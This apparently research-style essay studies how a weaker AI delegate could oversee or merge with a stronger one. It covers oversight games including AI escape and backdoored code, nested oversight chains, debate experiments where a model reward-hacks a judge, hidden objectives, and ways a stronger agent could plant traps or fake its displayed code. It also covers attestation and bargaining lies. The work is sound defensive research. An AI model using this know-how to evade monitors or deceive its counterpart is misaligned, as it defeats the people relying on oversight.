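1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the model it oversees wins 50% of the time. An overseer rated 400 points lower wins with probability 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%, and one rated 800 points lower wins about 1% of the time.

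Each model received two ratings for each game, one as overseer and one as opponent. Engels and colleagues compared these with the model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to depend on general capability in three stages:

- Below some level g1, a model can't really play, so getting a little more capable doesn't help. A toddler loses every game of chess.
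- Between g1 and g2, each extra point of general rating adds α points of skill at the game.
- Above g2, the model already plays as well as the game allows. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however much cleverer one of them is.

They tested this on a counting game in which players take turns adding one to four to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The models wrote programs to play it, and the programs' ratings showed both plateaus with a rise between them. If a weaker delegate has already reached the upper plateau on some narrow task, such as checking a short payment program against a simple rule, its counterpart's extra capability gives no advantage there.

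The four oversight games produced quite different patterns:

| Game | The overseer's job | Overseer's skill as general capability rises | Opponent's skill as general capability rises | Estimated success at a general gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work with other villagers to identify a hidden enemy | Rises faster than the opponent's | Rises | 13.5% |
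| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains planted hidden behaviour | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

If each point of general capability added one point of skill at every game, and no game favoured either side, a model 400 points behind in general capability would have a 9% chance of winning each of the four games. The 51.7% success rate in Debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by guessing, so it can't be compared directly with the rates in the other three games, which a player acting at random almost never wins.

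All four estimates also go beyond the data. The models' general ratings spanned only 274 points, so no pair with a gap of 400 played each other. Engels and colleagues extended the fitted lines and assumed they would not plateau. This matters most for Backdoor Code, where even the strongest opponents hardly exceeded 50% against the weakest overseers in the games played. Stronger models did better mainly because they more often produced hidden behaviour that worked. When it worked, it was no more likely to escape detection than a weaker model's. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that more capable models hide things better, though they might learn to.

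### A chain of overseers

A weaker delegate could divide a large capability gap into smaller ones. It could have a model it trusts vet a slightly stronger model, which then vets a stronger one still, until the delegate has a checker about as capable as its counterpart. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight.

Every link in the chain has to hold, because a model that wrongly passes one check becomes the overseer in the next. If the links fail independently, ten links that each hold 95% of the time will all hold only about 60% of the time. For all ten to hold 95% of the time, each would have to hold about 99.5% of the time.

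Shorter steps make each link more reliable, but they also require more links. Suppose that skill rises point for point with general capability on both sides. Let D be the whole gap, n the number of links, and A the advantage that the game gives an overseer against an opponent of equal capability, all in Elo points. Then the chain holds with probability

[1 / (1 + 10^((D/n − A)/400))]^n

For a gap of 800 points, this gives:

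| Links | Chance of success if the game favours the overseer by 600 points | Chance of success if the game favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 0.99% |
| 2 | 58% | 0.83% |
| 4 | 68% | 0.33% |
| 8 | 65% | 0.03% |

The chain helps a lot if overseers usually beat opponents of their own capability. If they win only half of those games, each extra link lowers the chance of success by more than the shorter step raises it, so a single attempt is best. A delegate should therefore find out how well its model can oversee an equal before building a chain.

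### Errors that similar models share

The multiplication assumes the links fail independently, which is doubtful when the models are alike. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are. Two accurate models often agree just because both are usually right. If each is 90% accurate and their errors are independent, they are both right or both wrong on 82% of questions. The measure subtracts the agreement accuracy alone would produce, and counts two wrong answers as agreement only to the extent that the models gave the same wrong answer.

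"Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight" measured how similar the mistakes of 130 models were on multiple-choice tests, comparing each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models made more similar mistakes. A weaker delegate that uses a checker from a different developer will therefore probably get a less independent check as models improve.

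If the same rare flaw defeats every link in a chain, the links tend to hold or fail together, and the chain may hold more often than multiplying their individual success rates suggests. Shared errors do harm when a delegate adds checkers to strengthen a link. Suppose a chain has five links that must each stop a bad model, each checker misses 20% of bad models, and one objection is enough to stop a bad model. With one checker per link, the chain holds 33% of the time. With three independent checkers per link, all three miss a bad model only 0.8% of the time, and the chain holds 96% of the time. If the three always make the same mistakes, the chain again holds only 33% of the time.

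Similarity between an overseer and the model it judges may also make each link in a nested chain less reliable than it looks. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 others and found that, after controlling for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled its own. The largest of three Qwen models in the study marked 71% of the smallest one's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. Each overseer in a nested chain is most likely to overrate the kind of model it has to judge, which is only slightly more capable than itself and perhaps the next version from the same developer.

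### What the 2026 experiments add

Several experiments in 2026 used more capable models and varied the gap between the models, the judge or both. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. The stronger model in each pair proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether it was correct. They then added a critic, another copy of the stronger model, which could agree or disagree with the solution.

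| Stronger model and judge | Solved by the stronger model alone | Solved by the judge alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B, code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points, or +7.3 with a simpler prompt |
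| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B, code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points (not significant) |

The score gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked what it said. The gap in solving ability doesn't explain the pattern, since the critic helped across both the widest and the narrowest gaps. In the two pairs where the critic didn't help, it was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge often summarised the critic instead of checking for itself. Among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, the smaller gpt-oss model had done its own checking in 67–82% without a critic and in 16–31% with one. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge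 that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

Further rounds of argument changed almost nothing in that experiment. They did matter when Google DeepMind used a judge's verdicts to train the stronger model. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging judge accepted its solution. The model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising, because it was learning to persuade the judge. When a critic argued against each solution, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy with the critic peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. It peaked at 72.6% without a critic and at 77.3% when the researchers rewarded answers that were actually correct.

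They then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. It became unreliable sooner, but letting the solver reply to the critic made up for much of the loss. Debate also needed careful balancing, because without a length limit the critic soon won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think that a critic will exploit the judge unless the rules restrain it, and they report that a separate study by Wells and colleagues found critics doing so.

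Debate may also be the wrong format for a very weak judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two strong models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With the same two models advising different judges, the collaborative procedure beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did worse by 3.7% and 2.8% for stronger ones. A delegate should be careful about relying on such a consensus, because two strong agents that have agreed to cheat the delegate could also present one.

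*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) kept the debaters fixed and varied the judge across a much wider range. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, and another copy argued for a false one. The judges were people without expertise in the subject and eight language models, from small open ones to GPT-5.2. Each judge answered before and after the debate. Across all the experiments, 507 people took part, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic.

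People's accuracy at choosing between two statements rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, which is still not much better than guessing. They did not improve when a single adviser argued for one statement and answered their questions. Among the models, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that may be due to chance. None of the three small open models improved significantly, and one fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. People therefore benefited from debate despite being much weaker than the debaters, but being weaker may have hurt the small models. This matters for a delegate that is itself a small model, because its principal might judge some debates better than it can.

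Combining judges helped people more. When Carro and colleagues combined people's votes, giving more weight to confident judges, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. For models, the benefit depended on variety. The researchers gave some model judges true beliefs about the topic and others false ones, then had panels of seven discuss each debate. During discussion, accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels drawn from several different models, but fell from 50.9% to 48.1% in panels of copies of one model. In the panels of copies, a minority with the right answer gave in to the majority more often than a minority with the wrong one.

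### Known answers and unknown objectives

The researchers could measure success on nearly all these tasks because they knew the answers in advance. They could run the program on test cases or look up the solution to the mathematics problem. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing, before using a critic, whether it classifies answers better than the judge does and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. A weaker delegate can do this for payment programs by collecting a few hundred that it knows to be good or bad. But it has no such examples for testing whether a critic can tell if the delegate's counterpart would honour a merger. Audits of planted objectives are closer to that problem because the auditors are looking for a hidden objective, but they usually failed against the hardest targets.

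The stronger models also had no goals of their own at stake. Researchers told them which side to argue, asked them to play a villain, or rewarded them for persuading a judge. When Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction, apparently because solving the problems correctly was an easier way to win. They call this a mild test. A delegate with an objective of its own would have a reason to keep it, and giving correct answers to mathematics problems would not conflict with that objective.

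Finally, these experiments average a judge's accuracy over many questions of about equal importance, so a judge that is right 90% of the time scores well. That score is weak evidence that oversight would work in a merger, where the stronger delegate can be honest about everything except the most important clause.

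## Checking a jointly built successor instead of the stronger agent

A weaker delegate that cannot reliably oversee a stronger one could instead check the successor they build together. The successor has no hidden past, and both delegates can watch it being built. This was part of Dai's 2008 case for merging, and it is plausible when the delegates are equally capable. It is less clear what the weaker delegate learns by watching if only the stronger one fully understands what they are building.

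### Why displayed source code proves little

The stronger delegate could send a file containing a complete, harmless program and claim to run it while running something else. A demonstration wouldn't rule this out, because it would only show that one of the delegate's machines can run the file.

In the online discussion *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, one participant proposes logs that the other agent may check at any time against the declared program, but admits that logs could show only that a certain program is running, not that nothing else is. To rule out hidden programs, the weaker agent would have to use up the stronger agent's spare computing power. If the stronger agent has 1,000 chips and its declared program needs 400, the weaker agent could demand solutions to puzzles that should keep the remaining 600 busy.

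But if the stronger delegate knows a method that solves the puzzles in half the time, it has 300 chips free for something else. Another participant objects that the counterpart might have a faster algorithm or a hardware trick that the checker hasn't thought of. The problem gets worse as the capability gap grows, because the weaker delegate can estimate how much computation a puzzle needs only from the methods it knows.

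### Building a new machine under joint supervision

Tim Freeman proposed a way around this, which Dai relayed in 2009. To prove to agent B that it runs source code S, agent A agrees to let a new machine, A′, replace it. A and B monitor the building of A′ together, so both see that it will run S. A then transfers everything it owns to A′ and shuts down. A no longer gains by showing a false program, because whatever program it shows will control its assets.

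If both agents want this assurance, each has to go through the process, and one of them has to go first. Dai's extension avoids this by having them build a single machine for both. Dai called the technique secure joint construction, and it works as follows:

1. The two delegates bargain until they agree on a program for the successor.
2. They build the successor where both can observe it, and each confirms that it runs the agreed program.
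3. Each delegate transfers its resources to the successor and shuts down.
4. If both have transferred, the successor carries out the agreed plan. If only one has, the successor acts for that one alone, exactly as that delegate would have acted.

The last step contains the fallback clause. Without this clause, a delegate that transferred first would take a serious risk, because the successor might spend that delegate's assets partly on the goals of a partner that had kept everything. With the clause, if only one delegate transfers, the successor becomes a new body for that delegate. Neither delegate loses by transferring, so it doesn't matter who goes first. Dai acknowledged that the argument assumes the necessary technology exists.

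### Which outcomes a merger can enforce

Commenters on Dai's proposal worked out which deals such a merger could enforce between two players. In their model, each player names a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If both name the same plan, the merged machine carries it out. Otherwise each player's fallback applies.

The answer depends on each player's security level, which is the highest average payoff it can guarantee itself even if the other player only wants to hurt it. A plan is enforceable if and only if it gives each player at least its security level. "Enforceable" means the plan is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player can do better by changing only its own choice. A player offered less than its security level would refuse and guarantee itself that level instead, while a player offered at least that much gains nothing by refusing, because the other player's fallback can hold it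 to its security level.

For example, suppose two delegates represent rival delivery firms. Each can share its customer data or withhold them, and the stronger one can also start a price war. The table gives their profits in thousands of dollars, with the stronger delegate's first:

| | Weaker delegate shares | Weaker delegate withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger delegate shares | 60, 40 | 30, 50 |
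| Stronger delegate withholds | 75, 10 | 45, 25 |
| Stronger delegate starts a price war | 20, 0 | 10, 5 |

Without a merger, each delegate does best by withholding, no matter what the other does, so both withhold and get 45 and 25. A merger can make both share, which gives them 60 and 40.

It can also enforce a much worse deal for the weaker side. The stronger delegate's security level is 45, but the weaker one can guarantee itself only 5, because of the possible price war. Under a plan in which only the weaker delegate shares, the stronger one gets 75 and the weaker one gets 10, both above their security levels. The weaker delegate would be worse off than with no deal, but refusing would leave it with 5 if the stronger one's fallback is a price war.

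That threat may not be credible, because a price war would reduce the stronger delegate's profit from 45 to 10, but a Nash equilibrium doesn't require threats to be credible. Dai's fallback clause is milder, since it has the successor act as the remaining delegate would have acted. The stronger delegate would have withheld its data, so the weaker one would keep 25 by refusing. The weaker delegate therefore has good reason to insist on Dai's wording.

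The result assumes that the players know each other's payoffs and can see whether the transfers have happened. It does not determine which of the many enforceable plans they would choose. Dai replied to one critic that the aim was to do without courts, and that bargaining was a separate problem.

The model also makes checking very easy. In another version, Dai imagined a construction service that receives a string of text from each player and builds one machine for each distinct string. If the service builds only one machine, the players know they submitted the same program. Any agent, however weak, can compare two strings. But the theorem assumes that both players also know what the program does.

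### When one builder understands more

The stronger delegate will probably propose the better design, and it can hide something in that design. Even people can do this to each other, as in the Underhanded C Contest, where programmers competed to write code that looked innocent to a reviewer but did something malicious.

With a machine-checked proof, the weaker delegate can check a design without understanding it. The weaker delegate writes a specification, the stronger one supplies a program and a proof that the program meets it, and a small proof checker checks the proof. *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests using formal verification this way when AI agents pass code to each other. The talk *Provably Safe AI* reports that AI systems given only a specification produced a verified program 27% of the time in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny. When the program already existed and only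 the proof was missing, success rose from 68% to 96% in a year. But somebody still has to write the specification, and nobody has an exact one for "serves both principals fairly".

The stronger delegate could also tamper with the construction. In 1984 Ken Thompson described how to corrupt a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. His compiler added a backdoor whenever it compiled the login program, and it added the code that did this whenever it compiled a new version of itself, so the source code of both programs looked clean. Two delegates can defend against this by rebuilding the compiler from its source with separate tools and comparing the results bit by bit.

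Hardware is harder to check. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on AI treaties between hostile states, notes that the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks. Researchers have planted malicious functions in a chip by changing only the impurity concentrations in the silicon, which left the circuit layout unchanged. The essay explains a draft proposal by Naci Cankaya in which each side keeps its own chips and only light passes between them. An optical splitter, which contains no electronics, gives both sides a copy of the data going in and out. The device that fingerprints this traffic is deliberately simple. It cuts the stream into fixed slices, because recognising where each answer ends would take more complex hardware, which would be harder to trust.

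Two delegates could adapt this idea by running the successor on two machines, one supplied by each side, and telling the bank to act only when both send the same instruction. A single corrupted machine could then stop the successor but not redirect its money. This fails if the stronger delegate can break into both machines, and it doesn't protect against a hidden clause in the program that both machines run.

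In *How could AIs see each other's source code?*, a defender of joint construction argues that neutral ground gives both parties equally little control over the surroundings. A critic answers that this only restates the original problem of trust, since an agent that would break a promise might also secretly build a second successor or fail to shut down. The defender replies that the joint successor would outcompete anything left behind. That reply is convincing if the successor holds nearly all the resources and knowledge of both sides, but less convincing if the stronger delegate kept its best methods to itself. A weaker delegate also can't assume that both sides have equal control over the surroundings.

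### What a simple design costs

The weaker delegate could refuse any design that it cannot understand. One participant in the same discussion suggests that people dealing with an AI apply a strict version of this rule and refuse to cooperate unless the AI can convert itself into a form that runs on one inspectable processor in a sealed box, with code that lends itself to proofs. The participant compares this to airport security, which only has to make smuggling hard enough that travellers prefer to leave contraband at home, even if some smugglers are cleverer than the checkpoint's designers. The participant concedes that the comparison fails when the gap in intelligence or power is large.

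Another participant asks what anyone could learn about a full-sized AI from a folded-up one. That is a good objection to the rule for an existing agent, but a successor can receive the assets in its simple form and stay that way, provided its program forbids it to rewrite itself into something more complicated.

A simple successor will probably perform worse. In the earlier example, two delegates with assets of 70 and 30 divide the merged total in proportion to what they put in. Suppose the best design raises the total to 110, while the best design the weaker delegate can understand raises it to 104.

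| Choice | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets if the design is honest | Weaker side gets if it contains a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex design | 77 | 33 | 0 |
| Simple design | 72.8 | 31.2 | Not applicable, because it would find the trap |
| No merger | 70 | 30 | Not applicable |

The weaker delegate does better on average with the simple design if it thinks the complex one has more than a 5.5% chance of containing a trap. An honest stronger delegate gets 4.2 less from the simple design than from the complex one, but still 2.8 more than from not merging. If the simple design raised the total to less than 100, merging would bring no gain.

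The loss could be much larger than in this example. The most capable agents today are large neural networks, and nobody knows how to write a short, readable program that does the same work. One compromise is a simple core that controls the accounts and treats complex models as advisers. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) divides the work in a similar way to train a model under privacy rules. A small trusted part holds the model's state and the source of randomness, sends the heavy calculation to fast but untrusted chips, and recalculates random samples of their work. A successor's core could check arithmetic that way, but if it has to judge its advisers' business plans, it is overseeing models more capable than itself.

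The fallback clause also conflicts with keeping the successor simple. To act exactly as the stronger delegate would, the successor has to contain something like a copy of it, which the weaker delegate can't read. The clause could instead return the assets to whoever sent them, which works for money but not for information. Alternatively, the successor could carry the copy in a sealed component that starts only if the weaker delegate fails to transfer its assets. The weaker delegate would then have to verify only the seal and the switch that starts the component. If the switch works correctly, the weaker side will still have everything it owned when the component starts.

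### Successors that learn their objectives

*Joey Marcellino's Shortform* points out that the "source code" of a superintelligence is likely to be a neural network, and that proving things about it may take too much computation. A commenter replies that it is unclear whether superintelligences will still be built that way once AI has improved itself far enough. But two delegates that used anything like present technology to merge would have to train their successor.

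The two agents could train the successor together, agreeing on the training program, data and hardware and watching every step. They would then know which calculations produced the network's weights, but not its objective. The fair agent and the grasping agent described earlier both return a deposit when future business depends on it. If the training data contain only cases of this kind, rewarding the return of deposits rewards both objectives equally. The successor could end up with either one, and a perfect record of its training would not show which.

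The stronger delegate may also be better at predicting what a given training recipe will produce. If it knows the random numbers that set the starting weights and the order of the data, it can privately run the training a thousand times with different numbers and propose the ones whose result it likes best. The two sides can prevent this by choosing the random numbers together after they have fixed everything else. Each picks a secret number between 0 and n − 1 and sends a fingerprint of it. Then both reveal their numbers, add them and take the remainder after dividing by n. The result is random if either side chose at random. The fingerprints prevent whoever reveals second from choosing the result.

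The training data are harder to make safe. Szablewski and colleagues found that hidden quirks were generally much harder to detect in models trained to imitate another model's answers. The weaker delegate therefore has reason to refuse training examples written by the stronger one, but those examples may contain much of the skill that made the merger attractive.

Joint training is still much better than accepting a finished model from the counterpart. Both sides have all the training data, and in Lamerton and Roger's study, access to the training data helped auditors more than questioning the models did. Both sides can also save copies of the network during training and see when a suspicious behaviour first appeared.

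### What attestation and proofs of training certify

Two delegates can't always watch the same machine, so they may need evidence about a computation that happened elsewhere. One source is a trusted execution environment, an area of a chip that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how such hardware attests to what it runs by producing a signed measurement, in effect a fingerprint, of the software loaded at launch. The signature traces back to the manufacturer, so a distant party can compare the fingerprint with that of the agreed program. *EnclaveX* (2026) covers the processors that do most AI work, describing attestation that a chip is a genuine NVIDIA Hopper processor running in its confidential mode.

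With this approach, the agents largely rely on a chip company instead of Freeman's jointly monitored factory. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that the strength of the evidence depends partly on how much one trusts the hardware vendor's attestation system. A weaker delegate also has to trust that its counterpart hasn't stolen a signing key or broken into the chip, and both are easier for someone who has the machine on its own premises. The fingerprint describes the software at launch, so it doesn't show what the program will later learn or download.

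Attestation can cover test results as well as programs. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes earlier work on signed "property cards" that record a model's scores for performance, fairness or safety. *PAL*M* (2026) applies the idea to large generative models, using secure processors that can handle heavy computation. A card shows what a particular model scored on a particular test, so the weaker delegate still has to decide whether the test was any good.

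The other main source of evidence is cryptographic. A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, so a delegate could prove something about a network while keeping the weights secret. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving what it answered, because training is long and often involves random choices. It describes two systems that attempt to prove training, Kaizen and ZkAudit.

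*zkLLMPoT* (2026) avoids most of the computation by proving the finished model's score instead of its training. The trainer commits to the finished weights, so it can no longer change them. An auditor then chooses some texts, and the trainer proves the model's score on them. For the operations that the benchmark covered, producing a proof took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking it took less than half a second, which suits a verifier with very little computing power. The paper calls the score an "objective value", meaning a number that training is meant to improve. It doesn't show what the trained agent will pursue.

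Some methods require less computation but certify less. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a ledger that records, for each training step, which documents the trainer used and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes checking a model's answer by following a random path backwards through the network and testing the arithmetic at each point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a data centre that both sides trust repeat parts of the training.

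| Method | What a successful check certifies | What the weaker side still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware attestation | A genuine chip loaded the agreed program | The chipmaker, and the chip's resistance to attack |
| Kaizen | The model came from a stated training procedure | That the procedure produces a good objective |
| ZkAudit | The committed weights came from training on the committed data, and later answers about them are correct | That the auditor asks the right questions |
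| *zkLLMPoT* | The committed model gets a stated score on the auditor's texts | Its behaviour on all other texts, and how it was trained |
| Training ledger | Nobody has altered the records since | That the training really followed the records |
| Random-path check | An answer probably came from the committed weights | That these are the right weights |
| Partial re-running | The repeated parts of training lead to the recorded results | The data centre, and the parts nobody repeated |

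The last gap in the table may be the most serious in practice. *If you can't trust then verify* gives a rule for random audits: after n checks without a failure, there is 95% confidence that less than 3/n of the work is improper. After 300 clean checks, that limit is about 1%. But random audits will probably miss a single altered segment of a long training run. Training is also harder to repeat in pieces than answering questions, because the computers normally exchange results throughout and tiny differences in calculation can build up unless the training is exactly reproducible.

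These methods can give a weak verifier good evidence about where a successor came from, and some take very little computation to check. A delegate that wants to know the successor's objective has to combine them with audits, and it should expect those audits to miss things.

### Transferring assets in stages

One commenter on Dai's proposal suggested that the two sides transfer their resources visibly and gradually. With ten instalments, the delegates in the earlier example would hand over 7 and 3 at a time. If the stronger one always goes first, the weaker one never has to hand over an instalment before the stronger one has handed over its own.

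Another commenter replied that instalments don't solve the problem. Any method that made each instalment safe would also make a single transfer safe, and without such a method somebody can still lose an instalment. This seems right about the risk that a partner fails to hand over its share. But instalments also let the weaker side watch the successor while it controls only a tenth of the assets. This would expose a clumsy or badly designed successor, though a greedy one could behave well until the last instalment arrived. Some assets are also hard to divide. A licence may be transferable only as a whole, and the first part of a trade secret may be enough for someone to guess the rest.

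A third party can hold back some of the assets for longer. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers deals between people and AI systems that may be plotting against them. People would pay the AI by donating to a foundation that serves its interests, and would let it spend part of the money once they had partly confirmed that it kept its side of the deal. Most of the money would probably stay in escrow until people could look back and judge the AI's conduct. In a merger, an independent holder could similarly keep part of each principal's wealth out of the successor's reach for some years. This would limit what a bad successor could take but delay the gains from merging.

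A third party that approves the successor's design needs to understand the delegates, unlike one that only holds money, so it may be capable enough to cheat them both. The stronger side may also bribe it, as it might bribe a hired checker. Cankaya's proposal gives the neutral party a narrower job. When the two sides' computers disagree about an audit, a third computer could examine the same inputs and outputs inside the sealed room and assess how serious the problem is.

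In 2008 Dai discussed an alternative to merging, in which a group of agents all rewrite themselves to pursue a common objective while a trusted third party verifies that they have done it. Dai asked who could be the third party when only two agents are left, and thought the process might stop with two large groups because nobody would remain to verify the last agreement. The same question applies to joint construction, which was supposed to need no third party, if the weaker builder can't check the design or the hardware without outside help.

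The question isn't urgent for delegates that represent ordinary people, who can turn to chipmakers, cloud companies, auditors and courts. It would become urgent if mergers left two blocs in control of nearly everything, because any third party would then depend on them for electricity and safety. The blocs could still use a simple device, such as an escrow program on hardware that both had inspected. The weaker bloc would do best to have it built early, while independent experts could still help inspect it.

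## How a capability gap changes the terms of a merger

Two delegates that both trust their successor still have to agree on how much it will do for each of them. A capability gap affects that bargain in several ways, not all of which favour the stronger side.

Suppose a strong delegate and a weak one would have 100 units of resources between them if they merged. If they don't merge, the strong one will have 50 and the weak one 20. These amounts are their disagreement points. The merger therefore creates 30 extra units, which they have to divide.

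### Dividing the gains when both sides can check everything

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for such problems, which economists call the Nash bargaining solution. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement points. If the strong delegate gets x and the weak one gets 100 − x, the product is

(x − 50) · (80 − x)

The product of the two sides' gains is largest at x = 65, where each side gains 15 and the product is 225. Splits of 70/30 and 60/40 both give 20 × 10 = 200. The strong delegate therefore gets 65 and the weak one 35.

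Nash proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks an outcome if another would make one side better off without making the other worse off. It treats the two sides alike if their positions are alike. Its answer doesn't depend on the scale on which either side states its utility, or on options that it wouldn't have picked. The condition about scale solves the problem in the plot of land example, where a delegate gained influence by multiplying all its utility numbers by ten. Under Nash's rule, that multiplies every product by ten, so the same outcome still wins.

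The weak delegate gets the smaller share here even though it has checked everything and nobody has lied. The tilt comes from power, because the strong delegate would do better alone. If S and W are the two disagreement points, the strong side's share is

(100 + S − W) / 2

Each unit a side adds to its own disagreement point therefore gives it another half a unit in the merger. Some other rules are harsher on the weak side. Dividing the total in proportion to what each side brings, as two delegates did in earlier examples, would leave the weak side with 28.6.

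A strong delegate may also be able to worsen the disagreement point on purpose. Only the difference between S and W matters in the formula, so a threat helps the delegate who makes it if carrying it out would hurt the other delegate more. For example, the strong delegate might threaten to undercut the weak one if talks fail, which would leave the strong delegate with 45 and the weak one with 5. If the weak delegate believes this, the split becomes 70 and 30. But in the example of the two delivery firms, a price war would cost the strong firm 35 and the weak one 20. If the firms can pay each other, Nash's rule gives them 60 and 40 without the threat and 52.5 and 47.5 with it, so the strong firm would lose by making it.

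The successor also needs instructions that produce the agreed split, which weights alone don't provide here. A successor that maximises w1·U1 + w2·U2 at equal weights is indifferent to how it divides the 100 units, because moving a unit from one side to the other leaves the sum unchanged. At weights of 0.51 and 0.49, it gives everything to the strong side. Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), a forerunner of his paper with Russell, describes the general problem and suggests adjusting the utility functions slightly so that the best outcomes no longer lie along a straight line. The delegates could also write the shares directly into the successor's program.

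### Passing off 50 as 60

Nash's rule uses both disagreement points, and the strong delegate knows more about its own than the weak one does. Suppose the strong delegate uses doctored sales forecasts to pass off its 50 as 60. The merger then seems to create only 20 extra units, and the split becomes 70 and 30, so the strong delegate gains 5. If it could pass off its 50 as almost 80, it would take nearly all the gains, but any higher claim would make the merger look pointless.

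The weak delegate has the same incentive, because it would get 40 if it could pass off its 20 as 30. If both exaggerate by 10, the lies cancel out and the split is 65 and 35 again. If the exaggerations add up to more than 30, there is no deal. A capability gap matters because it may leave only one side able to exaggerate. Critch lists the incentive to exaggerate among six open problems for AI systems with several owners and ranks it as the second hardest. He adds that an owner might also misreport its beliefs to exaggerate how much the system's decisions matter to it.

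The weak delegate may still be able to catch the larger lies. In *Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design*, Green and Laffont (1986) studied agents of this sort, whose true situation determines which claims they can make, and asked when the revelation principle still holds for them. Under this principle, if some set of rules achieves a result while people lie, another set achieves the same result while making honesty everyone's best choice. Economists rely on the principle when nobody can check anything, but it can fail when partial checking is possible.

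For example, suppose the weak delegate's inspection exposes every exaggeration above 10 and misses the rest. If the weak delegate expects a lie of 10, it can subtract 10 from every claim. The strong delegate still claims 60, the weak one treats this as 50, and they are back at 65 and 35. The strong delegate has to exaggerate to get 65, even though the lie deceives nobody. If it honestly reported 50, the weak delegate would treat this as 40, and the strong one would get only 60.

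No rule that makes honesty the best choice could produce the same terms. Under such a rule, a delegate that has 60 would report 60 and receive 70, its correct share. But a delegate that has 50 would then also claim 60 to receive 70, so honesty would not be its best choice.

Green and Laffont showed that the principle holds, roughly, if A can pass for C whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C. This example fails that condition, because 50 can pass for 60 and 60 for 70, but 50 cannot pass for 70. If the weak delegate could check nothing, any figure could pass for any other and the principle would hold. But honest reporting would then require some penalty for high claims, such as a greater chance that the talks fail.

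Expecting the lie protects the weak delegate, but it hurts honest counterparts and prevents some good mergers. For example, a strong delegate might truthfully report a disagreement point of 75 when merging would create a gain of 5. The weak delegate treats the claim as 65 and offers 72.5, so the strong one refuses. The weak delegate also has to guess how large a lie it would miss, which is harder when the counterpart knows more tricks. If it subtracts 10 when lies of 20 can get past it, the strong delegate can still gain 5 by lying.

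Matters are worse when neither side can check the other. In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an item is worth to them, and who may or may not gain by trading. They proved that, without money from outside, no voluntary arrangement can guarantee a trade every time both could gain. Even partial checking can sometimes make such an arrangement possible. So verification can help the strong side too, by allowing deals that would have failed because of suspicion.

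### Promises that the weaker side doubts

The weak delegate may know both disagreement points exactly and still doubt that the merged agent will keep its side of the bargain. Suppose it gives its promised share an 80% chance of being honoured and expects nothing otherwise, since it will already have handed over its 20 units. A promise of y is then worth 0.8y to it. An honest strong delegate keeps 100 − y and gains 50 − y. The product of their gains is

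(0.8y − 20) · (50 − y)

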